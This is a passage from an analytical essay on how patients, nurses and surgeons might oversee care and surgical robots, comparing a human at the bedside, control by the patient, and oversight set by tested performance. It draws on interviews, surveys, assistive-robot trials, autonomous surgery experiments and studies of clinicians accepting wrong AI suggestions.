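| Nielsen and colleagues | 16 nurses in three focus groups; 4 intensive care patients and 4 relatives in individual interviews | A robot still in development, presented in a scenario (nurses) or a short video (patients and relatives) |
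| Sengul and colleagues | 38 intensive care nurses in seven focus groups | AI and robots in five scenarios |

The interviews with German patients and relatives took 13 to 26 minutes and contained a single open question about the robot's possible drawbacks, while the nurses' focus groups each ran for two hours. The interviewer was also a doctor on the project team, which may have discouraged criticism. One patient said she was not afraid of the robot because "when a person is there too, everything is okay". Another disliked the thought of being moved by a "soulless being". A third pointed out that a robot is never in a bad mood.

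The nurses had more to say about noticing problems. One described a robot turning a patient with a wound, which the nurse might not see and the robot could not point out as a colleague would. A relative worried that the nurse would end up talking to the robot instead of the patient. In both cases the nurse is still working in the room. A hospital could therefore follow a rule requiring a human presence without achieving much of the rule's purpose, if operating the robot takes up the nurse's attention.

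Sengul and colleagues quote two nurses in Istanbul who imagined themselves as the patient. A 32-year-old woman said she would not want a robot to touch her, but that it could do tasks involving no contact. A 30-year-old woman said that the nurse is often the patient's only source of support, and that without her the patient might become more afraid. Nurses see frightened patients every day, so their guesses deserve some weight, but these nurses are healthy and have a professional stake in the answer. The first nurse's objection is also narrower than the presence view, since it covers only touch. A male colleague came closer to that view, saying he would never leave a patient alone with a robot.

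Nurses in both countries cared about accountability. One Istanbul nurse said that staff would be at fault if they followed an AI recommendation without questioning it and the patient was harmed. A German nurse expected to be liable if she failed to control the robot properly, and another thought she could not control a voice-operated robot unless she stood right next to it.

This is a good reason to name a responsible person and give them controls that work, but a weaker reason to keep someone at the bedside during safe tasks. A doctor can answer for a treatment from her office, as doctors already do for most of what happens on a ward overnight. If a machine moves too fast for anyone to stop, a nurse beside it only takes the blame for something she could not have prevented.

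### Therapy with autistic children

The presence view is easier to defend when patients cannot easily speak up for themselves. In 2016, Coeckelbergh and colleagues published *A Survey of Expectations About the Role of Robots*, an exploratory survey of people with a stake in robot-assisted therapy for autistic children. Philosophers had mostly discussed its ethics without asking them. Respondents generally approved of using robots. The researchers nonetheless concluded that it would be wise not to replace therapists, and recommended "supervised autonomy", in which the robot runs parts of the session itself under a therapist's supervision. They expected this to win more trust than a robot working without a therapist and to improve the therapy.

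Such a robot mostly plays and talks, so the recommendation doesn't fit well with the idea that only dangerous tasks need a human. But it reflects what adults want for children, and a ten-year-old might have preferred to be alone with the robot. The boy with the number-game robot Kiwi was scared only at first. This suggests that a child may need company most at the first few meetings and may not need a therapist at every session.

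### Being there and watching from elsewhere

Human presence and human oversight don't always go together. A patient's sister at the bedside may not know how to stop the robot. An operator in another city can't hold the patient's hand, but may be able to stop the robot within a second.

Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, asked about remote watching directly in a survey of 4,135 US adults in May 2017, published as *Automation in Everyday Life* (2017). The survey also described a robot caregiver that would live with an older person and do everything a human health worker does. Most people had heard little or nothing about such robots, though a majority found the idea realistic (Pew Research Center, 2017). The chapter on this question, *Americans’ attitudes toward robot caregivers* (2017), reports that 41% would be interested in one, mainly because it would reduce the burden on the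 family and provide better care.

In a summary of the results by the technology blogger Wladawsky-Berger (2018), 48% would feel better about the robot if a human operator could monitor it remotely. For about half of the public, then, a remote monitor would not clearly improve matters. Some of them may have been happy with the robot alone, while others may have wanted somebody in the house, or no robot on any terms. These groups would want very different things from a care service, and the percentage by itself does not separate them.

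In the same survey, 87% favoured requiring driverless vehicles to have a human in the driver's seat who could take over. The two questions are too different to show that people value a person on the spot far more than one at a distance. One asked about a legal requirement and the other about a feeling, and a car can also kill people who never agreed to ride in it. A fair test would offer the same people the same care robot with a nurse in the room, with a nurse on a screen and with neither.

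The interviews give some idea of what patients would lose if the human presence were remote. The Catalan patients spent much of the day on their mobile phones and found great comfort in it, so people can evidently reassure patients from a distance. But these patients were talking to husbands, children and friends. A stranger watching through the robot's camera would not offer the same comfort, and one of the German nurses thought that a camera might make people feel monitored. A remote operator would probably also notice less. They would see that a patient had fallen out of bed, but could easily miss a cold hand or the smell of an infected wound. Even in surgery, where the patient is asleep and needs no conversation, the Vanderbilt patients expected the surgeon to be in the room.

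### Surveys on medical AI

In newer surveys, people answered similar questions about medical AI rather than robots. This software reads scans or suggests treatments but does not touch the patient. The surveys show how much people want a human to check a machine's work when the stakes are low.

*Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports on a Pew survey of 3,488 US adults in June 2026. For translating between a patient and staff, 52% were open to AI if a human did a final review, 26% would let it work entirely on its own, and 12% wanted it to have no part. For decisions on insurance claims, 5% would let it work entirely on its own and 46% wanted it to have no part.

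These answers give some support to both views. The share of people willing to let the software work without human review fell from 26% to 5% as the consequences grew, which is consistent with the graded view. Yet for translation, twice as many people wanted a human review as saw no need for one. Respondents may have considered that translation errors can be dangerous, since a mistranslated allergy could kill someone. A final review also involves much less than a human presence, because the reviewer could be in another building and never meet the patient.

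Gallup similarly found, in a survey reported in November 2026, that over half of US adults were comfortable with AI making decisions about diagnosis and treatment, but only if a clinician could review and override them (Vaidya, 2026, *Patient comfort with AI’s clinical decisions tied to provider oversight*). In Pew's survey, by contrast, 60% were uncomfortable with AI being part of their own diagnosis and treatment. The clinician's explicit power to override probably explains some of the gap, though the polls differ in other ways.

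In the largest survey, Felix Busch of the Technical University of Munich and his colleagues questioned 13,806 patients in hospital radiology departments in 43 countries, as Refractor's *AI is everywhere in healthcare now* reports. Of these, 72.9% wanted AI to assist while clinicians made the final decision. Only 4.4% supported diagnosis by AI alone, and 6.6% wanted diagnosis without any AI. The patients' main worry, shared by 61.8%, was that they would see less of their doctors.

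Among patients in very poor health, 56% had a negative view of medical AI, compared with about 7% of those in very good health. Busch could not explain the difference. It fits the Catalan woman's remark that the really ill need a person most, but sick people may also have had worse experiences of medicine in general.

Public attitudes to robots seem to follow the same pattern. *People are warming up to robots at work* (Hale, 2026) reports that support for robots at work is growing, but trust remains low for jobs that require empathy and human caregiving. However, a question about being cared for by a robot covers everything from washing to comforting, so people who reject the idea as a whole might still accept a robot that turns them in bed while a nurse talks to them.

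### The cost of staying

A rule that someone must always be present would remove much of the reason for having robots. Suppose a ward has 30 patients and a nurse takes each one's vital signs three times a day, spending two and a half minutes each time. A robot that did these rounds alone would save 3 hours 45 minutes of nursing time a day. If a nurse had to go with it, the ward would save nothing. It might even lose time because, as a relative in the German study pointed out, somebody has to charge the robot, check it and explain it to new patients. Nurses can also miss visits. One Catalan patient said the nurses had promised to come three times a day but came twice.

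The rule is even harder to keep at home. An older person who always has a human carer in the house hardly needs a robot caregiver, and many who would use one have no such carer. In German surveys cited by Nielsen and colleagues, 40% of people over 70 rejected help from robots on principle, but 82% of older people could imagine using one if it let them live at home for longer. Older people may accept a robot to avoid a nursing home, even if they would rather have a kind nurse.

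Some people would also rather not have a human there, though the evidence again comes from chatbots, not robots. West Health (2026), a US health policy organisation, surveyed more than 5,500 adults with Gallup in late 2025 and found that a quarter of US adults had used AI for health information or advice. Of the recent users, 18% had been too embarrassed to talk to a person, according to Eurasia Review's *Millions Of Americans Now Consult AI Before, After*. Gallup adds that 14% could not pay for a visit, 16% could not get to see a provider, and 21% had felt dismissed or ignored by one. The last figure is a problem for the presence view, which tends to assume that the person in the room is kind and attentive.

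Typing an embarrassing question is very different from letting a machine wash you. A robot that helps someone on the toilet spares them from being seen by a stranger, but it also handles their body, which is what the 32-year-old nurse in Istanbul did not want. Even for conversation, West Health found that most people preferred a provider when the subject was sensitive. Embarrassment is a reason to let some patients send the nurse out, but it does not show that most would.

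Defenders of presence can reply that the value of the time saved depends on how the hospital uses it. Several of the Istanbul nurses welcomed robots for transport and paperwork because the robots would give them more time for patients. On the imaginary ward, a robot could take two of the three daily readings and a nurse the third. This would save two and a half hours, and every patient would still see a nurse every day. The nurse could spend some of the saved time with whoever was most frightened that day, whether or not a robot was doing anything to them.

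The weak point in this reply is that nobody has promised to spend the time that way. Six of the eight German patients and relatives raised the subject of staffing, and one relative feared that the robot would replace the nurses. That fear is reasonable, because a hospital that buys a robot to save four hours of nursing a day would be tempted to employ fewer nurses. Patients would then lose their two or three minutes of company and get nothing in return. Anyone who relies on this reply to justify using robots for safe tasks should therefore ask for a guaranteed amount of human time per patient, written into the staffing plan before the robot arrives.

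That guarantee is easier to defend than requiring a person beside every robot. In the interviews, patients wanted somebody to come, look at them properly and ask how they were. They gave little sign that this had to happen while a robot was taking their temperature. The case for a nurse staying throughout is much stronger when the work frightens patients or involves handling their bodies, but nurses can't always tell which work that is from the task alone. Some patients will want a nurse there for a blood pressure reading, and others would rather have the robot wash them in private.

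## The case for giving the patient control

Supporters of patient control think the best overseer of a robot is often the person it is helping, even when staff are available. A patient being washed by a robot in private, for example, can feel that the water is too hot and tell the robot long before a nurse could notice anything wrong. This option is easy to overlook because the phrase "human oversight" does not specify which human, and in a hospital most people would take it to mean a nurse or a doctor.

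The patient knows where it hurts and what she wants done, and the robot is working on her body or in her home. Control may also be valuable in itself. Someone who depends on carers to eat and dress may have little sense of agency, which is the feeling of controlling an action and its consequences. A robot that did everything by itself could replace the carers without restoring that feeling.

### Four ways to run the same robot

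Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, asked 21 people how much control they would feel over a household robot. The researchers recruited them at a US university. All were aged 18 to 34, and 18 were women. They watched a 90-second video of Stretch, a wheeled robot with one arm, and read about four versions of it:

- a fully autonomous robot, which follows commands and also starts some chores unasked
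- a user-programmed robot, which learns chores from the user's demonstrations
- an operator-steered robot, which a professional controls from elsewhere
- a user-steered robot, which the user controls from home or away

For each version, participants rated six statements from 1 to 5, on matters such as control, predictability and responsibility. The researchers averaged the ratings into one score and used a regression to estimate how much each feature of a robot raised or lowered it. For participants who did not mention trusting third parties, the result is

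score = 3.365 − 0.865 × A − 1.996 × T + 0.980 × A × T

A is 1 if the robot acts autonomously and 0 otherwise. T is 1 if a third party programs or steers the robot and 0 if the user does. The manufacturer of the fully autonomous robot and the professional operator both count as third parties.

| Robot | Calculation | Predicted sense of agency |
|---|---|---|
| User-steered | 3.365 | 3.4 |
| User-programmed | 3.365 − 0.865 | 2.5 |
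| Fully autonomous | 3.365 − 0.865 − 1.996 + 0.980 | 1.5 |
| Operator-steered | 3.365 − 1.996 | 1.4 |

Because of the last term in the formula, the two losses do not simply add up. Autonomy lowers the score by almost 0.9 when the user is otherwise in charge, but when a third party is already in charge, it changes the score by −0.865 + 0.980, a rise of about 0.1. Yang and colleagues found no significant difference between the ratings of the two robots that had a third party in charge. Participants expected to feel about equally powerless over both, even though a human makes every movement of one and none of the other, which would put them at opposite ends of a scale of autonomy.

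Trust in the operator added 1.25 points, which would raise the operator-steered robot's score to 2.6, about level with the user-programmed one. Yang and colleagues doubt that people would fully trust an operator with every household task. A patient might trust her own therapist more readily than an unknown professional, but the survey did not include that option.

The abstract's claim that the user-programmed robot "highly preserved" users' sense of agency is too strong for a predicted score of 2.5 on a scale with a midpoint of 3. The robot's one-point advantage over the autonomous version may also come partly from the user's ability to step in, rather than from the programming alone. According to the description, a dissatisfied user could take over the user-programmed robot with a controller, but not the autonomous one. Participants read that they could turn any version off only with a switch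 on the robot itself.

### Plants, a mother and a child with allergies

Participants then ranked the four robots for eight household tasks. The researchers dropped two from the analysis because those tasks confused participants. Across the other six, participants wanted more involvement when they thought the consequences could be worse. They also wanted more involvement when a robot was helping than when a person was.

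For watering plants and bringing in the mail, participants mostly preferred the fully autonomous and user-programmed robots. Over 90% of those who stressed the low risk ranked one of these two first. More than a third of participants worried about security or trust, such as a stranger seeing their parcels and address. One would let an outside operator water the plants only if the operator was also "a plant person".

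Two tasks involved caring for others while the participant was out of town, by feeding the dog or playing board games with an ill mother. Participants most often ranked the user-steered robot first for these tasks, but they disagreed about second place. Forty-three percent ranked the user-programmed robot above the operator-steered one, including everyone who mentioned distrusting third parties. Others wanted a human steering the robot, even a stranger, so that the mother would feel less lonely.

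The last two tasks were making a snack for a child with allergies and fetching the participant's own medication after surgery. For both, participants overwhelmingly ranked the user-steered robot first and the fully autonomous robot last, with one writing, "I only trust myself here."

These rankings support control by the user, who is not always the person receiving care. The participant was also the patient only in the medication task. In the allergy task, the parent would steer the robot while the child had an allergic reaction. The mother in the board-game task might prefer a robot she could send out of the room to one her son or daughter operates from another city. A rule that gives control to "the user" can therefore take it away from the patient, particularly if a relative bought the robot.

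Participants also only imagined controlling the robot, which took no effort. A few ranked the user-steered robot lower because they doubted they could operate it well, and someone recovering from surgery would have more reason to doubt it. Experiments with working robots better show how much effort people will put in to stay in control.

### A robotic arm and ten people with spinal cord injuries

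*How Autonomy Impacts Performance And Satisfaction* (Kim, Knudsen and colleagues, 2012) compared manual and automatic control of a robotic arm. Ten people with spinal cord injuries used the arm for one or two hours a week over three weeks. An earlier paper on the trial, *On the Relationship between Autonomy, Performance, and Satisfaction* (Kim, Hazlett and colleagues), gives most of the detail. The participants were 41 years old on average and had lived with their injuries for about 17 years. Most could not grasp any of the six test objects unaided.

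The researchers randomly assigned participants to two groups. The manual group controlled each movement and rotation of the gripper. The automatic group clicked on an object on a screen, and the arm fetched it. Both groups picked up objects from one shelf at worktop height and another near the floor.

The automatic group needed far fewer commands than the manual group. The 2010 paper also describes it as faster, whereas the 2012 abstract reports comparable times by the end of the study. The *Clinical Activities* page of the University of Central Florida's Assistive Robotics Lab, which ran the trial, helps explain the difference. The manual group sped up with practice and roughly matched the automatic group on the higher shelf, but the automatic group was still faster at picking things up near the floor.

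The researchers had expected the automatic group to be more satisfied. On a questionnaire running from −3 to +3, it averaged 2.00, while the manual group averaged 2.19. Rupp and Behal (2022), in *Cyber Human Interaction*, later concluded that patients wanted manual control even though it took more effort. Behal had worked on the original trial, but the data do not support so strong a claim. The groups used different modes, so the scores do not come from people choosing between the two. Each group had only five people, and the standard deviations were 0.22 for manual control and 0.67 for automatic control. The standard error of the difference is

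√(0.22² / 5 + 0.67² / 5) ≈ 0.32

which is larger than the difference of 0.19. On the part of the questionnaire about self-esteem, the automatic group actually scored slightly higher. A safer reading is that a large saving in effort produced no visible gain in satisfaction, which is still surprising.

Participants also seem to have forgiven their own failures more easily than the robot's. In the automatic group, those who had to click more often were much less satisfied (a correlation of −0.90), while the correlation in the manual group was only −0.30. With five people in each group, this is only suggestive, but it would explain why a fairly reliable robot can still disappoint its users.

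Rupp and Behal suggest that disabled users may want more control than healthy users because they have fewer ways to feel competent. Healthy people are glad to hand over a chore, but someone who cannot use their arms may feel competent steering a robot to pick up a cereal box. If so, surveys of healthy adults may underestimate how much disabled people value control. Neither the trial nor the surveys tested this explanation.

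### One command, then a strawberry

Eating is a harder test than fetching a box, because the robot brings a fork to the user's face. In *Is More Autonomy Always Better?* (Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues, 2020), a robotic arm in a laboratory fed pieces of apple, strawberry and cantaloupe to ten people with mobility impairments. They were aged 28 to 57, and most had spinal cord injuries. Eight more people with impairments watched videos of an actor using the robot and answered questions online.

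In the low-autonomy version, the user chose the fruit, the angles for spearing it and bringing it to the mouth, and when to approach. The robot carried out each choice. In three partly autonomous versions, the robot made one of these decisions itself, either how to spear the fruit, when to approach, or how to deliver the bite. The researchers also showed each of those three versions with a deliberate error, from which the robot recovered after one try.

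Participants showed no statistically significant preference between the levels of autonomy. Ratings tended to be lower when the robot made errors, but on average participants said they would tolerate failures to pick up food about 30% of the time, and failures to deliver it about 25% of the time. Nobody noticed the deliberate timing error, a five-second delay. Participants found low autonomy more work than the fully autonomous feeding they had tried earlier, and automating a single decision did not noticeably reduce it.

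The results of this experiment are mixed, though later researchers sometimes cite it as evidence that disabled people choose control over convenience. One man with quadriplegia wanted to set the robot's speed himself, but otherwise to give a single command and have the robot "decide everything else". The six participants with the most severe impairments gave significantly higher scores on the questions about autonomy than the other four did, and rated the robot as more useful.

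Complete manual control was hardly practical for this task. One participant who owned a similar arm estimated that steering it to pick up a piece of fruit and bring it to his mouth would take about 45 minutes. The experimental robot took 1.5 minutes on average. With full manual control, he would probably have to ask a carer to feed him and would lose the independence the arm was meant to give him, so letting the robot handle the fork could give him more say over his meal.

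### Steering together

To share control of an arm, engineers often blend the person's commands with the robot's:

movement = α × robot's command + (1 − α) × person's command

In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025) tested how shared control of a robotic arm feels at different values of α, which sets how much the robot's command counts. The scale runs from 0, where the person steers alone, to 1, where the robot's command decides. They recruited 24 people from a general research pool, most of them under 31, and had them use a joystick to guide the arm towards objects.

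As α rose, the arm took a shorter path and participants felt less in control. People with a stronger sense of agency tended to have longer paths (correlation of 0.52). In some attempts, however, the arm followed a nearly ideal path while the participant's sense of agency stayed above neutral.

In the experiment, the blend applied only to the arm's direction. The arm moved only while the participant was pushing the joystick, so even at α = 1 participants could stop it by letting go, but they still felt less in control. Being able to stop a robot may therefore keep a patient safe without making her feel that the action is hers.

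Collier and colleagues then let participants set α themselves with a dial while grasping a water bottle or a golf ball on a tee. In 54% of 192 attempts, the average setting was around 0.5. This is weak evidence that people want an even split, because the dial started at 0.5 and participants didn't touch it after the task began in two-thirds of attempts. About 20% of attempts had nearly full assistance and 5% had none. That is surprising if people mainly want control, although able-bodied volunteers have little reason to see grasping a golf ball as an achievement. The researchers warn against applying their findings directly to disabled users.

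An older pilot study, *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics* (Gopinath, Jain and Argall, 2016), let 17 people, four of them with spinal cord injuries, adjust how a robotic arm helped them. All 17 settled on a setting. According to Collier and colleagues, users chose settings that did not perform best on the usual measures, even after trying the one that did. A designer who fixes α at its most efficient value would therefore override these users' preferences.

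In a newer study, few people wanted to steer the robot entirely alone. *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, a June 2026 paper, reports an experiment in which 25 people on a university campus used a joystick-controlled robot to shelve and sort objects. Direct teleoperation was preferred by 4% for shelving and 8% for sorting. Shared control without feedback was no more popular, at 8% and 4%. The remaining 88% in each task preferred one of several versions with visual or auditory feedback. People may mind a robot's help less if they can tell what it is doing.

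A person can also direct a robot without explicit commands. *Control Without Control* (2026) describes two assistive systems that respond to indirect cues in the user's behaviour, and reports that this reduced users' workload while preserving their sense of control. The feeding robot similarly waited for an open mouth before bringing the fork closer, so users could accept a bite with almost no effort or refuse it by keeping their mouth closed.

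### Why more autonomy need not mean less control

Letting a robot make more decisions does not necessarily leave the patient with fewer. Kim, Anthis and Sebo (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction*, reviewed 500 papers and rejected the assumption that control is a fixed quantity. They measure how much a human is involved while the robot runs separately from how far the robot itself works towards a goal. For example, a swarm of drones can do a great deal by itself even with a busy operator, while a robot that wanders at random has neither an operator nor a goal.

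The feeding robot can give the user a lot of control while doing much of the work autonomously. If the user picks each piece of fruit, sets the speed and decides when to eat, she controls most of what matters to her about the meal. The robot still has to find the strawberry, spear it and plan a path to her mouth. She gives up control of details like the fork's angle, which some people would miss and others would be glad not to think about.

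The taxonomy also distinguishes what humans decide before a robot starts from what they do while it is running. A woman could show a robot on Sunday how she wants her breakfast tray laid out, then sleep on Monday while it follows her instructions rather than a manufacturer's. In the regression by Yang and colleagues, this kind of control scored about one point higher than full autonomy. Steering in person scored almost another point higher, so programming provided only about half the gain of steering.

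Programming in advance works only for situations that the user foresees. Suppose the woman also teaches the robot to put two tablets on the tray, and then her doctor halves the dose. The robot will still put out two. Someone has to notice that the instructions are out of date, and for medicines a pharmacist or nurse is more likely to notice than the patient.

### Two people with a stop button

Patients and clinicians can divide control of a robot in practice by each holding an emergency button, as Jiang and colleagues report they often do during robotic ultrasound scans. The robot also stops by itself if the probe presses harder than a set limit, which in several systems was 25 newtons (roughly the weight of 2.5 kilograms).

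The two people have different information. The clinician can see the image and the position of the probe, while the patient can feel that it is pressing on a sore rib, even if the force is well under the limit. If they notice problems independently of each other, the fraction of harm that they can prevent together is

r = 1 − (1 − r_clinician) × (1 − r_patient)

In a hypothetical case where the clinician alone would prevent 60% of the harm and the patient alone 50%, together they would prevent 1 − 0.4 × 0.5, or 80%, if their failures were independent. The gain is smaller if they tend to miss the same things, such as a movement too fast for either to stop. Jiang and colleagues think these layers of protection increase trust, but they do not report an experiment comparing scans with and without the patient's button.

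A button lets patients stop the robot but not choose what it does next, and they may not always want more control than that. In two small studies that Jiang and colleagues cite, an expert steered the ultrasound robot remotely. All 18 patients in one study and 97% of the 28 in the other were willing to have such a scan again, even though Yang's participants felt least in control under this arrangement. Few people can find their own gallbladder on an ultrasound image, so they may be happy to let an expert steer as long as someone listens when it hurts.

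### When the patient cannot take charge

An anaesthetised patient cannot steer a robot or press a button, but she can make some choices in advance, such as which steps the robot may perform and which decisions must go to the surgeon. Like programming a robot beforehand, this cannot account for everything. When the surgeon finds something nobody expected, another person has to work out what the patient would have wanted.

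Dementia is harder because the patient is awake and may disagree with her earlier decision. The trial of the robotic arm does not help here, since the researchers required a minimum score on a test of cognitive impairment. If a woman agreed years ago to let a robot feed her but now turns her head away from the spoon, the robot should still stop, because refusing may be her only way of reporting pain or fear. If she had earlier refused robots but now seems content with one, the answer is less clear. Her family may know her well, but giving them control over the robot is not the same as giving it to her.

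Fatigue and illness can change how much control a person can use. *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (2026) describes how a 39-year-old man directed a mobile robot at home with hand gestures over twelve days. Sensors detected the gestures from the electrical activity of his muscles. The system's accuracy in recognising them varied from day to day, partly with his condition. The researchers cut the gestures for his right hand from five to three, and later added automatic alignment with objects and navigation between rooms. A single level of autonomy, chosen when a robot arrives, would probably not suit the same person every day.

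People also make mistakes when they control a robot themselves. In the trial of the robotic arm, some participants confused two ways of rotating the gripper. In an earlier test of another arm by the Assistive Robotics Lab at UCF, one of eight people with multiple sclerosis could not complete any of the five tasks, even after six weeks of training. The keypad may have been too small for users with tremor. Better controls and more practice would prevent some errors, and a robot can limit its force to a safe level no matter who is steering.

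Practice is little help when a patient first encounters a robot on the morning of a procedure. She may stop a harmless scan because the probe feels strange, or put up with pain because she assumes it is normal. Her stop button is more useful if a clinician tells her beforehand what to expect and asks how it feels during the scan.

Shared authority with a clinician, which Johnson, Mohan and Mendonca proposed for stroke therapy, addresses many of these objections, but the patient and clinician will sometimes disagree. A simple rule is that either can stop the robot and both must agree before it restarts. This works well for ultrasound, where the worst result of an unnecessary stop is usually a repeated scan, but badly when stopping is itself dangerous. A patient who panics halfway through a lift and presses the button could be left hanging above the bed, so her button should make the robot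 lower her gently.

The rule also lets the clinician overrule the patient, which is easier to defend in a hospital than at home. A man with a spinal cord injury might want to use a robotic arm to cook at a hot stove, even though he could burn himself. Other adults take that risk every evening without asking a therapist. If he understands the danger and nobody else is likely to get hurt, his therapist can advise him, and perhaps insist on a smoke alarm, but it is hard to see why she should be able to switch off the arm.

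## The case for letting tested performance decide

A surgeon who overrules a robot can make an operation safer or more dangerous, depending on whether the surgeon was right. Researchers can measure how often each happens, and on the performance view those measurements should decide how much oversight a robot gets. A hospital should require a surgeon to approve each cut if patients do better that way. If they do at least as well when the robot works alone, the hospital should drop the requirement so the surgeon can do more useful work.

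The argument starts from patients' own reasons for wanting oversight. A woman having her gallbladder removed probably wants a surgeon in charge because she expects him to catch the robot's mistakes and protect her from injuries such as a damaged bile duct. If a large trial found that supervising surgeons caused more injuries than they prevented, a hospital that kept the supervision because she had asked for it would defeat her purpose in asking. Some of the Vanderbilt patients already thought partly along these lines. Wu and colleagues report that participants commonly saw semi-autonomous robots as more "objective" than surgeons and expected them to make fewer errors. A survey in which people must assume equal outcomes cannot detect this reasoning, because it removes the difference that would change their minds.

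People can hold this view without being enthusiastic about autonomy. A trial might show that even a harmless-looking tablet-sorting robot needs a pharmacist at every step. The burden of proof also falls on whoever wants the robot to do more. *Toward autonomous robotic-assisted and microrobotic surgery* argues that, to justify their cost, autonomous robots for work inside blood vessels must improve clinical outcomes by making procedures safer or available to more patients.

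### Eight pig gallbladders

The best-known test of an autonomous surgical robot took place at Johns Hopkins University. *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reported that the robot completed a complex part of gallbladder surgery on eight pig gallbladders outside the body, with no human intervention. Axel Krieger, who led the work, explained in the Science Friday radio interview *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025) that the operation has three large parts: freeing the gallbladder from the liver, clipping and cutting the artery and the bile duct, and taking the gallbladder out. The robot did only the second part, placing three clips on each tube and cutting between them, so headlines about a robot that removed a gallbladder by itself go a little too far.

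The software runs on a da Vinci robot. According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a planning program receives recent images from the endoscope every three seconds and issues an instruction in words, such as "place second clip on left tube". If the images suggest a mistake, it issues a correction instead. A second program turns the instruction into about two seconds of movement. Both programs learned by imitation from about 17 hours of recordings of people operating the robot on tissue from 34 pigs. According to the project page for *SRT-H*, the team also deliberately put the robot into bad positions, such as a missed grasp, and recorded how to get out of them.

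The robot needed that training, because it corrected itself about six times per operation on average, according to the news site ZME Science. The 100% success rate therefore means that it finished every operation, despite making mistakes along the way. In a small comparison with one surgeon, it moved more smoothly but took about 41% longer. Krieger said the team ran it slowly so that someone could step in. People still loaded the clips and changed the tools.

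Eight successes in a row do not rule out a fairly high failure rate. A robot that failed on 31% of gallbladders would still get through eight in a row about one time in 20. Small failure rates also add up over a long procedure. The robot had 17 steps to complete, and if each one succeeded 99% of the time, independently of the others, it would complete all of them only 84% of the time. To reach 99% overall, each step would have to succeed 99.94% of the time. The robot also coped with red dye that imitated blood, but the tissue was on a bench and did not bleed or move with breathing.

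When the interviewer asked Krieger whether the robot would work independently, he answered, "Always surgeon supervision." In his plan, the robot does some portions of the operation while the surgeon watches and intervenes if necessary. This would help most late in the day, when surgeons are tired.

### Live animals and the first patients

The systematic review *Embodied Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* describes how an older robot called STAR had already sewn intestines together in four live pigs, and how researchers examined the results after a week. Across the experiments, STAR corrected its needle less often than expert surgeons did and spaced its stitches more evenly, but the wounds healed no differently. A robot can beat experts on a technical measure without the patient benefiting, so anyone who wants to base the decision on performance has to choose measures that matter to patients.

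Newer robots learn from demonstrations instead of following an engineer's plan. In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) attached sensors to a surgeon's hand-held instruments and recorded 849 demonstrations in four live rabbits. A robot trained on these recordings then operated on four other rabbits with an energised electrical cutting tool and removed the appendix in three of them. The software meant to recognise each phase of the operation failed with the endoscope in use, so the surgeon pressed a key to tell the robot which phase came next. Yee and colleagues do not claim full autonomy. No hospital would accept a success rate of three in four, but learned programs had advanced from SRT-H's bench test to surgery on live animals in a year.

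Removing a tumour is harder, because the surgeon usually has to take out the whole growth along with a margin of healthy tissue. *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* (2026) describes autonomous tumour removal in soft tissue as largely unexplored, and the earlier experiments it reviews simplified the task. In one, a robot peeled a rubber tumour off a soft pad and had no margin to cut. In another, the tumours were flat shapes on the surface of pig tongues. A robot could succeed at either task and still leave cancer behind in a patient. Reports can also make new robots sound more autonomous than they are. In *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (2026), humanoid robots removed the gallbladders of two live pigs, but a surgeon at a console controlled the robots.

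The evidence from patients comes from simpler work on hard tissue. *Clinical Accuracy and Patient Experience Following Robotic-Assisted Full-Arch Implant Rehabilitation* describes a small group of patients who received a full row of dental implants from a robot that its makers call autonomous. On average, the implants ended up less than half a millimetre from the plan. This accuracy compares well with published results for other methods, but the study had no control group. Every patient said they would choose the robot again. For soft tissue, a May 2026 review that Nordqvist cites found that the more advanced demonstrations had been done only in animals and on tissue outside the body. Nobody can yet say how patients would fare with a soft-tissue robot working alone, which is half of the comparison that the performance view requires.

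### Nineteen surgeons and a mock AI

The case also depends on how much a supervising surgeon adds. Some of the Vanderbilt patients worried that surgeons would rely on the robot too much, and an experiment by Morais, Godbole and colleagues suggests they were right to worry. STITCHES's *The surgeon in the loop* (2026), a summary in a surgical newsletter, describes the experiment as controlled, with two phases. Nineteen surgeons worked with 20 still images from robotic gallbladder operations, on which an overlay suggested where to cut, and they could accept or reject the suggestion. The overlays came from a mock AI, so the researchers could decide which suggestions would be wrong.

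The surgeons accepted 43 of 71 wrong suggestions (60.6%) and 76.9% of correct ones, and made the right choice 65.4% of the time overall. These percentages imply about 160 correct suggestions and 231 suggestions in total, but 19 surgeons judging 20 images each would have made 380 choices. Perhaps the surgeons saw overlays in only one of the two phases.

The surgeons could tell good suggestions from bad, but not very well. They accepted 72% of all suggestions, so if they had ignored the images and accepted suggestions at random at that rate, they would have accepted about 72% of the wrong ones. Because there were only 71 wrong suggestions, the true rate at which surgeons accept them could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 71%. The actual range is wider because each surgeon contributed several answers.

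Radiologists have done even worse. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms while seeing ratings they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggested ratings were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggested rating was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. Experience helped, but even with very experienced radiologists checking the suggested ratings, more than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions were rated incorrectly.

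### When oversight adds errors

The surgeons' acceptance rates make it possible to estimate when a supervisor helps. Let e be the robot's error rate, meaning the share of its suggestions that are wrong. When the surgeon rejects a suggestion, she makes her own decision instead, and h is the share of those decisions that are wrong. Without oversight, the error rate is simply e. With oversight, it is

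0.606e + [0.394e + 0.231(1 − e)]h

The first term covers the wrong suggestions that the surgeon accepts. The bracket covers the suggestions she rejects, which are 39.4% of the wrong ones and 23.1% of the correct ones.

Suppose a robot makes 1,000 suggestions and 10 are wrong. The surgeon accepts about six of the wrong ones and rejects about four. She also rejects about 229 of the 990 correct ones, so she makes some 233 decisions of her own. If 1% of those are wrong, she adds 2.3 errors, and the total falls from 10 to about 8.4. If 3% are wrong, she adds seven errors and the total rises to 13. Oversight reduces errors only if

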